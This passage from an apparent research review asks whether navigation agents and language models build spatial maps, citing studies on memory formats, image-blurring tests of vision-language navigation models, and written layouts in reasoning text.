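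The form of an agent's memory may matter more than how it explores. In *Thinking on Maps*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) let agents explore grid versions of areas in 15 cities and then asked them about distances, directions and routes. The agents planned routes substantially better when their memory was an ordered sequence or a graph, but their exploration strategy made little difference to their answers. However, the researchers designed these forms of memory, so an agent with a graph did not have to work out all of the map's structure itself.

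### Following directions through a building

Vision-language navigation models control robots that follow written directions, such as "go down the hall and stop by the window". The camera shows only what is in front of it, and most models keep a selection of earlier images as memory. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) altered the images, instructions and memories of four such models to find out which inputs affected the models' actions.

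All three inputs mattered, but people had marked only about 40% to 60% of the most influential image regions as relevant to the next move. The models were about as sensitive to things a person would have ignored as to the relevant ones.

In the memory test, which is the most directly relevant to maps, Makowski and colleagues blurred the stored images, starting with the oldest, and let the models continue.

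| Model | Success, nothing blurred | Half blurred | 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0% | 50.0% | 35.8% |
| DualVLN | 48.5% | 44.0% | 21.6% |
| AwareVLN | 58.2% | 49.3% | 15.7% |
| NaVILA | 50.0% | 48.5% | 14.2% |

The models clearly use their recent visual history, but blurring the older half of it hurts their performance only a little. They would need those older images to build a map of the whole route. But the directions usually lead onwards, so the models seldom need to know about places they have left. One test would be to ask them to return to the start. If they depend on a map built from the early images, the same blurring should then hurt their performance much more.

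The researchers also changed AwareVLN's internal activity to make it reason in text before acting. On a real robot, success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. They applied the change only after the robot had failed and did not compare it with letting the robot try again, so the reasoning may have helped, but some of the gain could come from the second attempt.

### Maps in the reasoning text

A language model can also write down what it has found and read it later. Each token it writes becomes part of its next input, so the text carries information from one step to the next, as the hidden state does in a recurrent agent. The text is outside the network and anyone can inspect it, so in one sense it is no more internal than a sketch on paper. But it would be odd to count the blind agent's memory as internal and exclude a written memory only because people can read it.

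It matters whether the program or the model drew the map. In the experiments by Sandfuchs and colleagues, the program redraws the revealed squares, so the program builds the map. If the model itself combines its partial views into a written layout, it has built a map. Theory of Space asks models to write out such layouts and checks them against the true ones. This shows what a model can report, but the model might not use the same layout when it chooses a route.

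Much of the spatial reasoning that models write out does not amount to a map. In the maze tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini often wrote out a breadth-first search, which lists every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on. This finds a route between two places but may leave nothing that helps with another pair. When the researchers repeated an earlier question, Gemini usually worked through the search again, while Claude Haiku sometimes referred to its previous analysis. Neither response is good evidence for or against a map, because the maze was still in the prompt for Gemini to search again, and Claude needed only its earlier answer.

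A written map is easy to edit. An experimenter could let a model explore, then delete the record of its observations and keep only the layout it had written. The experimenter could then run the false-wall test suggested for the Sokoban player by adding a wall to the text but not to the maze. If the agent ignored the false wall before it could see that the square was open, it would probably not be relying on the written map to navigate.

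A map that passed this test should count as the agent's own, but researchers should report it separately from a map in the network's activity, because the two could easily differ. The loss of spatial detail after GPT-OSS-20B reasoned might mean that the model had moved what it needed into the text, or only that it had chosen a move and no longer needed the detail. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by editing the text, but not by probing the activity.
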